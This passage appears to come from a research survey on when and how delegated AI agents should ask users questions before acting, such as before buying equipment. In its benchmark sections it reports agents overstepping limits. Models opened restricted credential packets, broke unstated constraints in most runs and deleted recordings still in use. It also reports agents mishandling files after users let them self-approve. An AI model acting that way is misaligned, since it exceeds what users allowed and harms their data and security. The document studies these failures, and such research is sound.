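REVOIR asks only if the second is higher. The researchers first tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the first answer was final, REVOIR running on Llama-3.1-8B with its largest word budget asked 5.6 questions per conversation. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. An agent that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold asked 3.9 questions when its first answer was final. When the user could correct it, that agent asked 9.9 questions and received 2 corrections. A version of REVOIR that valued questions only for reducing uncertainty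 asked 9.1 questions when its first answer was final, and its answers were slightly worse.

In the second test, set in a simulated kitchen, the agent had to carry out a request like making an omelette for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose preferences had appeared in its examples. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. REVOIR did better even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the others could ask along the way.

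Both tests used simulated users. In a small check on the factual questions, people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. Neither test involved a purchase, where a correction may come too late, as it would for offer B.

### Training a model to ask

Calculating the value of each question takes many calls to a language model. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small model, CIGAsk, to ask questions without this calculation. They rewarded it for correct final answers and added two further rewards.

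The first reward depends on when the model asks. It gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns nothing extra. The second reward depends on how much the question helped. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the ratio. If the reply raises that probability from 20% to 60%, the reward is 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33.

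Li and colleagues tested the model on questions about financial tables, such as a request for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table covers two years. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Score | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, always answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
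| Untrained, always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful questions | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |

Asking every time made the untrained model's answers worse. CIGAsk was far more selective, but most of its questions would still be unnecessary because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones.

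The training also depends on labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear, regardless of how serious a wrong guess would be. Offer A's price is equally uncertain whether or not the office can return the projector, so these labels would not teach a model to treat the two cases differently. The simulated user in training also always knew what it wanted and answered accurately, whereas an office manager may be unsure or mistaken.

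### When in a task to ask

An answer is worth less once the agent has acted on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here t is how far the agent has got through the task, and C(t) is the share of its actions so far that depended on the missing information. If that share is half, an answer can be worth at most half what it was at the start.

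To measure the effect, the researchers took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work. They compared these runs with runs in which the agent had the information from the start or never got it. They ran four models more than 6,000 times in total. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results measure how much an answer helps, not how well an agent notices that it needs one. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

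| What was missing | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (tool-use tasks) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use (tool-use tasks) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| A constraint (software repair) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Learning the goal helped a lot 10% of the way through a task but hardly at all after the midpoint. Learning a constraint kept more of its usefulness later on. Gulati and colleagues write in their summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their full results don't support this. In software repair, learning a constraint at 90% was still better than never learning it. On the tool-use tasks, knowing the constraint from the start made no difference, so those tasks couldn't show whether timing matters. Each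 row of the table is based on only 18 to 31 task-model pairs.

The researchers also let three models choose when to ask. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

In a purchase, an answer about the price limit keeps nearly all its value until the agent pays, because comparing offers doesn't commit the office to anything. After payment, the answer helps only to the extent that a return can recover the money. The agent should check the goal before it starts searching, for example by asking whether a large television would do instead of a projector. It can leave the question about price until it has real offers to show, as long as it leaves the manager time to reply.

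For long tasks, the agent also has to decide how often to check in. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models this as a trade-off in time. Each check takes the user a while, but an unnoticed mistake means redoing everything that came after it. In a pilot study, seven of eight people disliked checking only at the end, though one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". In the main experiment, 48 people supervised agents under both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the time they needed by 13.5%, and 81% preferred it. Because the model counts only time, it assumes that any step can be redone. An agent should check before making an irreversible payment, even if no check is scheduled.

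### Confirming above a fixed sum

Many offices would rather tell the agent to confirm every purchase over, say, $500. An agent with this rule would ask about A and B but not about C, which costs $480 and arrives after the presentation. The rule fails here because price is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. The office can recover the $1,450 it spends on A, but not the $540 it spends on B.

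A low price doesn't show that the user wants a purchase. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and $12 travel insurance. Among participants who had to approve every action, about two-thirds rejected each of these purchases. A $50 approval threshold would have let the agent make both without asking.

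The fixed rule's great advantage is that it doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. Ordinary software can enforce it, and the manager can predict what it will do. It also works when the agent has given a cap zero probability, because the agent still has to show the manager the $1,450 price. So it makes sense to use both methods, with the agent always asking above a fixed sum and using the value of information to decide whether to ask below it. If the office's purchasing policy sets the sum, the agent must get approval above it even when an answer seems worth nothing.

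People may find it hard to set firmer rules than this in advance. Another group in Yan's study could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for all spending, and 31 of the 35 chose "ask", which left each decision for later.

### Wrong and late answers

In the calculation for offer A, the manager's reply was correct and on time. Suppose instead that the manager misremembers the purchasing policy and gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Asking about the final sale is then worth 5.1 points, down from 7, because the agent sometimes buys after a mistaken yes and sometimes passes up a good purchase after a mistaken no. For the returnable projector, the value of asking falls from 1.5 points to 0.65.

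Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) prove a general condition in *CAPTURE* for an agent that must decide whether a new statement about a user's preferences is genuine. Asking is worthwhile if the burden of the question plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the agent's chance of error without asking. For example, an agent that assumes there is no cap when the chance of one is 30% will be wrong 30% of the time. If one answer in ten is wrong, the agent should ask as long as the burden of the question is less than that of a 20% chance of error. The condition treats all errors as equally bad, so it suits cases in which buying wrongly and refusing wrongly do about the same harm.

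Some users reply without answering the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had their simulated user brush off a fifth of REVOIR's questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave better answers than the alternatives tested when the first answer was final. But a brush-off is easier to handle than a confident but wrong reply, because the agent can tell that it has learned nothing.

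Waiting for a reply can also make the agent miss a deadline. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that a free answer never makes the agent's expected result worse, as long as asking leaves its options unchanged. An order cut-off breaks that condition. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the manager won't reply before the supplier's deadline for Wednesday delivery. If the agent hears nothing and buys the returnable projector just before the deadline, asking is still worth 1.2 points. If it keeps waiting and misses the deadline, asking is worth only 0.1 points, and at a 25% chance of no reply, asking does more harm than good. When an agent asks, it should therefore also decide what it will do if nobody answers. It can fall back on buying only if the purchase was already within its authority.

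### Approval fatigue

The more often an agent asks for approval, the less carefully people read what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents.

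Most of the actions people approve are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

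Inattention on this scale can make asking worse than useless. Suppose the manager approves every acceptable purchase but notices only 13.6% of those that break a cap. Of 100 final-sale orders like the one above, 70 are acceptable, and the manager also approves about 26 of the other 30. An agent that buys after every approval loses an average of 3.4 points per order, while one that buys nothing loses none. The manager would have to catch about 42% of the breaches for the agent to break even.

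Fatigue also makes some questions more burdensome than others. Dong and colleagues penalize the fiftieth question the same as the first, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. An unnecessary question about a cable makes the manager less likely to read the later one about a final sale, and the agent should consider that when deciding whether to ask about the cable.

An agent that learns from its user's approvals can also misread them. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping checks when they were short of time. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and deadlines, not preference. Even if the manager has approved 40 orders in a row, the agent can't conclude that the manager has no objection to such orders.

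Some users stop reading prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and five commercial agents, reports that the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automatic reviewer that users can barely control.

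An automatic reviewer can do some of the checking, such as catching a command that would wipe a database, since that is dangerous in almost any company. But it can't tell that $1,450 is over an office's cap unless someone has recorded the cap where the reviewer can find it. The manager's attention is best kept for unrecorded limits like this, which nobody else can check.

Users rejected 3% of single actions but 39% of plans. This suggests that people engage more when they see everything an agent intends to do, though plans may also need changing more often. This is another reason for the agent to put its doubts about an order into one message. The message should also point out anything unusual, such as that A costs more than twice what the office paid for the old projector. Even then, users may not catch everything. In Yan's results, people who were asked to approve each action saw a plain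 description of it every time and still let through 40% of the actions that nobody had requested, though some may have decided that they wanted the addition, such as a lounge pass.

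## Which questions to ask

Even when asking is worth the interruption, most of what the agent doesn't know about the office doesn't affect the purchase. The manager may have views on the projector's colour, the courier and whether the parcel can sit in reception overnight, but the agent could ask about all of these and still buy the same offer.

A fact can greatly affect the result and still not be worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sweet maker whose records list outdated ingredient prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the most profitable blend stays the same, so an agent planning the blend gains nothing by asking about it. Asking about the price of maltose is more useful because correcting it changes the most profitable blend.

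### Finding the limits that matter

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a method for finding the unknown limits that could change a plan. An agent's actions change features of the world, such as whether a carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features, called free, and may not change others, called locked. It doesn't know which group the rest belong to, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

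In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a carpet and would dirty it. The other good routes go through a closed door, and the robot either moves one of two boxes or takes longer to go around them. A third box and another door are not on any good route. The robot may need to ask about the carpet, the closed door and the first two boxes, but it never needs to ask about the third box.

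A feature is relevant if the agent's best plan would change it under at least one combination of answers. To find the relevant features, the agent first plans as if every unknown feature were free and notes which ones the plan changes. It then locks combinations of those features, plans again, and adds any other features that the new plans change. It stops when it has covered every combination and no new features appear. In the switch example, the method could skip 11 of the 16 combinations because earlier plans already covered them.

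In the projector example, a feature is anything about the purchase that the office might object to. Suppose the agent knows it may spend up to $1,000 at the usual supplier. That supplier also sells offer D, a dim projector that costs $900, arrives on Wednesday and can be returned. The agent doesn't know whether it may spend more than $1,000, use an unknown seller, accept a final sale or have the parcel sent to the manager's home.

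If everything were allowed, the agent would buy B, which is a final sale from an unknown seller. If the office ruled out unknown sellers or final sales, the agent would buy A, which costs more than $1,000. If the office also ruled out spending that much, the agent would buy D. None of these plans involves shipping to the manager's home, so the agent doesn't need to ask whether that is allowed.

### The smallest worst-case regret

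Three relevant features remain, and the manager may not have the patience for three questions. Zhang and colleagues let the agent send one message about a fixed number of features, and choose them by regret, which is how much better the agent could have done by asking about something else:

regret(q) = max over c and q′ of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

Here q is the question, q′ is any other question about the same number of features, and c is the set of unknown features the user would allow. The term u(q, c) is the value of the best plan available to the agent after it asks q and hears the reply. The agent asks the question with the smallest regret.

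Suppose a good projector on Thursday is worth $3,000 to the office and a dim one $1,500. Net of price, B is worth $2,460, A $1,550 and D $600. If the agent can ask about two features, it has three possible questions.

| Question | Worst case | Best result from another question | Result from this one | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller and final sale | The office allows only the higher price | A, $1,550 | D, $600 | $950 |
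| Price and seller | The office allows B but not the higher price | B, $2,460 | D, $600 | $1,860 |
| Price and final sale | The office allows B but not the higher price | B, $2,460 | D, $600 | $1,860 |

The agent should ask about the seller and the final sale together, because B needs both permissions. If it can ask about only one feature, it should ask about the price, since either of those permissions alone is useless.

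Worst-case regret doesn't depend on how likely each case is. If there is a 70% chance that the office allows the higher price, asking about the seller and the final sale is better on average only when the chance that the office allows both is above about 36%. An agent with reasonable estimates of these chances should use them. Worst-case regret suits an agent that has just started working for an office and has nothing to base estimates on.

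Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random grids with ten carpets that the robot might or might not be allowed to dirty. It chose questions as good as those found by exhaustive search, and was much faster for longer questions. A simpler greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four and all ten were relevant.

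The method assumes that the answer about one feature is no evidence about the others. That is probably false for offices, since one that bars unknown sellers is more likely to bar final sales too. Like the value-of-information rule, the method misses any limit the agent has never thought of.

Language models have trouble telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Tang and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which only a simulated colleague knew some of the facts. They paired facts that changed the best plan with similar ones that didn't. In one task, it mattered that the first vehicle had to be back by 10:00, but not that the second had to be back by 10:40. The three models that asked questions regularly uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the irrelevant ones before submitting their first plan.

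Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On one set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the facts that mattered. In this benchmark, ordinary optimisation software identified those facts by solving each problem with and without them. A delegated agent could similarly check the limits it can think of by making a plan for each possible answer before it asks.

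### When no plan is known to be allowed

The 2018 method starts from a plan that the agent already knows is safe, such as buying offer D. Without D, the agent knows of no offer it may buy. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, extended their work to this case. The agent asks about one feature at a time until it knows either that some plan would change only free features, and is therefore safe, or that every plan would change at least one locked feature, so no safe plan exists.

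Their small example has two plans. Both change feature 1, but the first also changes feature 2 and the second also changes feature 3. For the projector, suppose finance may have frozen the equipment budget, which would stop any purchase. Offer A also needs permission to spend more than $1,000, and offer B needs permission to buy from an unknown seller on final-sale terms. There is a 50% chance that the budget is available and a 60% chance of getting each permission.

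The obvious approach is to pick the plan most likely to be allowed and ask first about the part the user is most likely to approve. The agent would begin by asking about A's price.

- If the answer is yes (60%), it asks about the budget and is finished after two questions.
- If the answer is no (40%), it asks about B's seller and terms. A second no ends the search after two questions, and a yes means that it must ask about the budget as well, which makes three.

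The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24 questions.

It is better to ask about the budget first. Half the time the answer is no, and the agent can stop after one question because neither offer is possible. Otherwise it asks about A's price, and needs a third question only if that answer is no. The agent asks an average of 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions.

The best order depends on the probabilities. If the chance of a yes is 90% for the budget but only 10% for each of the others, starting with the budget takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with A's price takes 2.09, because the agent will probably hear no twice and can then stop. When success is unlikely, the agent should ask the questions that would rule it out soonest.

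Computing the exact best order of questions is slow, taking about 41 seconds per question in grids with 14 carpets. Zhang and colleagues devised two quicker rules, which favour asking about features whose answers would unblock or rule out many plans. These rules needed nearly as few questions as the exact method.

If no safe plan exists, the agent should tell the user, and it can also say what would have to change. A manager who hears on Monday that the budget is frozen can still borrow a projector, but an agent that keeps searching or quietly buys offer C takes that chance away. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rule for this. The agent should act if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, and ask if each possible preference can be met but no single action suits them all. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest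 change that the user's rules permit.

In a test of models on 4,320 puzzles about matters such as meetings and apartments, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly between acting, asking and proposing a change 93% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in cases where it could have just acted. The task's wording contributed to such errors. On a second set of puzzles, arranged in pairs, the model got both puzzles right in 77% of pairs with the original prompts and in 98% when the prompt stated what a reply must contain.

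### Choosing between reward functions

So far the agent has known how the user values price and quality, and has been unsure only about permission. Active inverse reward design doesn't assume the agent knows those values. It extends inverse reward design, in which a robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up an agent to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the best flight on her test list, a $7 daytime nonstop. Because the agent never wrongly picked an overnight flight from that list, she forgets to penalize overnight flights, and the agent later buys one.

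Alice's final reward shows only which flight she likes best. To learn more, the agent asks her to choose between two reward functions that ignore stops. One would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. She prefers the $7 nonstop to both, but her choice of the first shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. An office agent could likewise ask a user to compare two projectors that differ only in price and return terms, even if it would buy neither.

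The agent updates its beliefs with the formula from inverse reward design, but compares Alice's choice only with the options it gave her. It picks those options so that her answer should reveal as much as possible about her true reward. The agent can also fix most of the weights and ask Alice to set the remaining one or two, perhaps with sliders, while she watches how the agent's choices change.

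Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choosing flights and navigating a grid, with up to a million candidates for the true reward. After as few as five answers, small questions chosen at random did better in new settings than ordinary inverse reward design. Questions chosen for what they would reveal did better still, and often recovered the true reward completely.

These results depend on simulated designers who made errors exactly as the formula assumes, so they don't show whether people can answer such questions. As described earlier, an agent that picks questions by how much they reveal may ask about colour before it asks about a cap. The method also can't learn about a feature missing from the setting it asks about. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) reduced this last problem by repeating the questions as the agent met new groups of settings and having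 it plan cautiously in the meantime. In simulations, this version adapted quickly to features it hadn't seen before.

### Users who have no answer yet

Alice knows what she wants but forgets to write it down, whereas an office manager may have no opinion about how bright a projector should be. Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark around this second problem, called CoShop, and released it in June 2026. Their 25 sweater shoppers often needed examples or explanations before they could answer.

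CoShop borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature. Buyers can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before judging an experience feature, and they need an explanation before judging a credence feature, such as an unfamiliar fabric. For a manager who knows nothing about projectors, brightness is probably a credence feature. An agent that asked "How many lumens do you need?" would get no useful answer, but the manager could decide after learning that a dim projector looks washed out in a room with windows.

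In each test, an agent talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences formed during the conversation. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target, an item a real customer bought or rated highly. There were 100 shoppers each for clothes, films and books.

Saracay and colleagues tested five frontier models, and none exceeded 56% accuracy in any category. The researchers attribute this to the conversation rather than the search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received every preference at the start, but 27.6% when it had to draw them out. No model helped shoppers form more than 54% of their preferences on average. All five asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to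 confirm something they had already said clearly.

Two further tests support this diagnosis. When the researchers replaced the agents' item descriptions with complete ones during the conversation, GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. When they gave shoppers complete descriptions and all their preferences at the final step, the shoppers chose better items than the agents had first recommended.

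The size of the drop depends partly on the benchmark's rule that a shopper can't form a view of a credence feature without an explanation. But GPT-5.2 averaged only 57% when shoppers could answer every question directly, so the rule can't account for all of it. Newer models have replaced all five and may do better.

### Four forms of question

An agent that has decided what to ask about still has to choose how to put the question.

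| Form | Example for the projector |
|---|---|
| Open question | "What should I avoid when I buy this?" |
| Choice between offers | "Would you rather have A for $1,450, or B for $540 with no returns?" |
| Proposed rule | "I'll buy only something we can return. Is that right?" |
| Standing limit | "Should I avoid final sales on future orders too?" |

An open question is the only one of the four that invites the manager to mention a limit the agent hasn't thought of. But the manager has to think of that limit unprompted, and may not know that final sales are an issue. Researchers often exclude very open questions from experiments, so there is little evidence about how well they work. The simulated colleague in Tang et al. answered only questions about specific objects, because otherwise an agent could ask "any other constraints?" and receive every hidden fact at once. A real manager would be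 unlikely to remember them all.

In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared specific open-ended questions with multiple-choice questions. They took 100 business planning problems and removed requirements such as whether a delivery van must return to the depot. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro then questioned a simulated user.

| Form | Runs that recovered every important requirement | Questions per run |
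|---|---|---|
| Open | 47% | 3.2 |
| Three options, user must pick the closest | 45% | 2.4 |
| Three options, or a correction in the user's own words | 51% | 2.4 |

The differences are modest, but the last form did best and needed fewer questions than the open form. Users rejected all three options in 132 of 1,129 replies. Without the option to reject all three, each of those replies would have given the agent a wrong answer that looked like a real one. The office manager needs the same option, because someone who must choose between A and B may pick A when both are unacceptable.

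Choices also seem easier to answer. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), a user study of tools for gathering clients' requirements, participants rated choice-based responses clearer than free text when an AI was involved. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) treats comparing two outcomes as generally less work than judging whether one is worth more than a given amount. In its tests, comparisons were very effective early on, but questions about amounts did better overall.

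However, a choice between real offers can be hard to interpret. If the manager prefers A to B, the reason could be the seller, the return terms or both, and the agent can't tell whether it has found a limit or a preference. The agent could narrow down the reason by asking the manager to compare two offers that differ in only one respect besides price. Asking "Would you take B at any price?" would help to separate a limit from a preference.

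Answering an assistant's questions can make people less careful about the recommendation that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as having a smart lock installed within a week. For half of them, an assistant first asked two questions, each with two options, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves. It then made a recommendation that followed their answers but sometimes broke a requirement, for example by taking two weeks.

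People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% when the flaw was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a tailored answer, and nobody had to use the lock. Still, an agent that has just asked the manager about return terms should recheck the delivery date itself, since the manager may not check it.

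The easiest question to answer is a proposed rule that the user can accept or reject. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) uses yes-or-no questions and notes that an agent can often make a good decision without knowing all of a user's preferences. But a user who says "no" may not give a reason. In Tang et al.'s tasks, when 19 people played the colleague and saw a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the same part left it out of only 7% of its replies, so tests with simulated users can make proposals look more informative than they are. After a "no", the agent should ask which part is wrong.

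A question that isn't worth asking for one order can be worth asking if the answer sets a standing limit. In the earlier calculation, asking about the price of a returnable projector was worth 1.5 points and took 2 points of the manager's time. If the same cap applies to ten similar orders, one answer could be worth as much as 15 points. The answer is worth only 1.5 points if the manager would object to the first breach, because the agent would then learn about the cap without asking. Asking about standing limits is most useful when the manager wouldn't notice the agent's mistakes.

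The answer to a question about today's offers may not help with tomorrow's. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a bound on regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another, whereas a close estimate of what the user values does. Once the manager chooses A over B, the agent can buy the projector, but it still has little evidence about whether the manager would accept a $12 cable on final sale.

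A standing rule against final sales would also apply to the cable, perhaps wrongly, because the manager agreed to it with projectors in mind. The agent should therefore propose a rule limited by price and time, such as "no final sales above $100 until the end of the year". It can base the dollar figure on past orders and let the manager change it.

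## How language-model agents behave when a limit is missing

A method for choosing questions only helps an agent that suspects there is something to ask about. Respecting an unstated limit can take four abilities. The agent has to notice that a limit may exist, for example that an office might object to a final sale. It may then be able to infer the limit from a purchasing policy or a calendar. If the evidence isn't enough, it has to ask. Finally, it has to act on what it knows at checkout. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it could note in its reasoning that offer B is a final sale and then buy it anyway. Most tests of language-model agents combine the four abilities into a single score, so a low score doesn't show which one was missing.

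### When instructions leave out a constraint

AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, provides the most direct evidence of what agents do when a limit is missing. Each of its 48 tasks comes in a complete version and the six defective versions described earlier. The researchers tested two DeepSeek models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses, which are the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. They ran every combination of task, version, model and harness three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

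A run succeeds only if it is both complete and compliant. It is complete if the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliant if the agent broke none of the constraints in the complete version.

| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
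| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents usually failed to finish when their instructions lacked a clear goal or context. When only the constraints were missing, they finished as often as they did with full instructions, but only 4.7% of runs complied with the constraints, and none of those runs finished.

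Agents also asked least often when constraints were missing. An agent with no goal can't make much progress without asking, but it can keep working when a ban is missing.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have raised the success rate. For each run that included a question, they substituted the same agent's average result with full instructions. When constraints were missing, the runs with questions came from agents that averaged 64.8% success with full instructions. Only 4.9% of runs included a question, so the estimated gain was 0.049 × 64.8, or about 3.2 percentage points. When goals were missing, it was 24.1 points. The method could overstate the gain because it assumes a complete answer and ignores any constraint the agent broke before asking.

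How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. In a harness called NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. One DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of these runs in NullClaw and in 3.0% in OpenClaw.

### Could the agents have inferred the limits?

The success rate of zero is hard to interpret because the scoring includes constraints that the agents never saw. In the scheduling task, the version with missing constraints omits the ban on opening a "validation packet" and the warning that the packet exposes protected credentials. It also includes an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is following the request, and by the Restatement's test it could reasonably believe that it had permission. The researchers' guidelines for writing these versions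 allowed such encouragement, so other tasks may contain it too.

Some tasks may have contained a clue to the missing limit. When GLM-5.3 created a storage bucket in the Codex harness, it read a packet of root credentials in all three attempts. A careful agent might have questioned why the job called for them, at least after opening the packet. But none of the 2,880 attempts across 20 pairings of model and harness succeeded, so it is more likely that the tasks lacked the necessary information than that every agent lacked the same skill.

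The versions with ambiguous constraints test inference more fairly, because they still contain a ban, though a less explicit one. Across all 48 tasks, agents succeeded in about a third of these runs and broke a constraint in just over half.

Some limits leave no evidence. Suppose two offices have identical ledgers and calendars and send the agent the same message, but one manager has an unwritten rule against unknown sellers. The proof from Zhao and colleagues described earlier shows that the agent must treat the two offices alike until it asks a question. It can buy from an unknown seller for both, refuse to for both, or ask both managers. A test built on such limits therefore measures how cautious an agent is, not how well it understands the user.

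AM-Bench also can't show whether an agent's caution is well judged, because the restricted material is off limits in all seven versions. An agent that never opened anything unfamiliar would look compliant, but in a real office it might also refuse to read documents it is allowed to read, such as the purchasing policy.

### Limits an agent can discover

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tried to avoid this problem in *Implicit Intelligence*, published in February 2026, by including only limits that an agent could discover. Their 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone. The agent receives a short request and can inspect apps and settings before changing them, but it can't ask the user anything. Each scenario usually has three to five criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios, though it met an average of 72.7% of the criteria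 per scenario.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings. Four of the six recordings are older than the 90-day retention limit, but unfinished reminders still refer to two of those four. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 relied on the dates and deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2% of scenarios overall, checked the reminders and kept the two that the user still needed.

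Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs in which the agent could have found what it needed. In one common failure, the agent acted on what it had at the start without looking for anything more. It didn't try to infer the limit because it didn't notice that there might be one.

Newer models haven't clearly improved. As of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the leaderboard for Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test with 53.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% and GPT-5.4 Pro 43.9%. The last update listed on the leaderboard was March 10. Each score has a margin of error of almost seven points, so the order of these models is uncertain.

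The scores also depend on how the researchers chose the scenarios. One language model drafted a scenario, another attempted it, and the first made it harder until the second failed or the rounds ran out. Human experts then reviewed the scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed.

The test keeps only requests that at least one leading model passes and at least one fails. Requiring a pass makes the test fairer, because it suggests that an agent could meet the hidden requirements with the information available. The other condition removes everything that leading models already do reliably. Suppose these models all handle 800 of 1,000 everyday requests correctly, all fail 100 and disagree on the other 100. The test would keep only the last 100, and a model that passed 48 of them would score 48%, even though it had handled 848 of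 the original 1,000. If the models instead all failed 800 and all passed 100, a model with the same score would have handled only 148 correctly.

A score of 48.3% is therefore useful for comparing agents on hard cases, but it doesn't estimate how often an agent breaks unstated limits. The filter may also favour later models, because the researchers selected scenarios that earlier ones had failed. This possible advantage makes the lack of clear improvement more striking.

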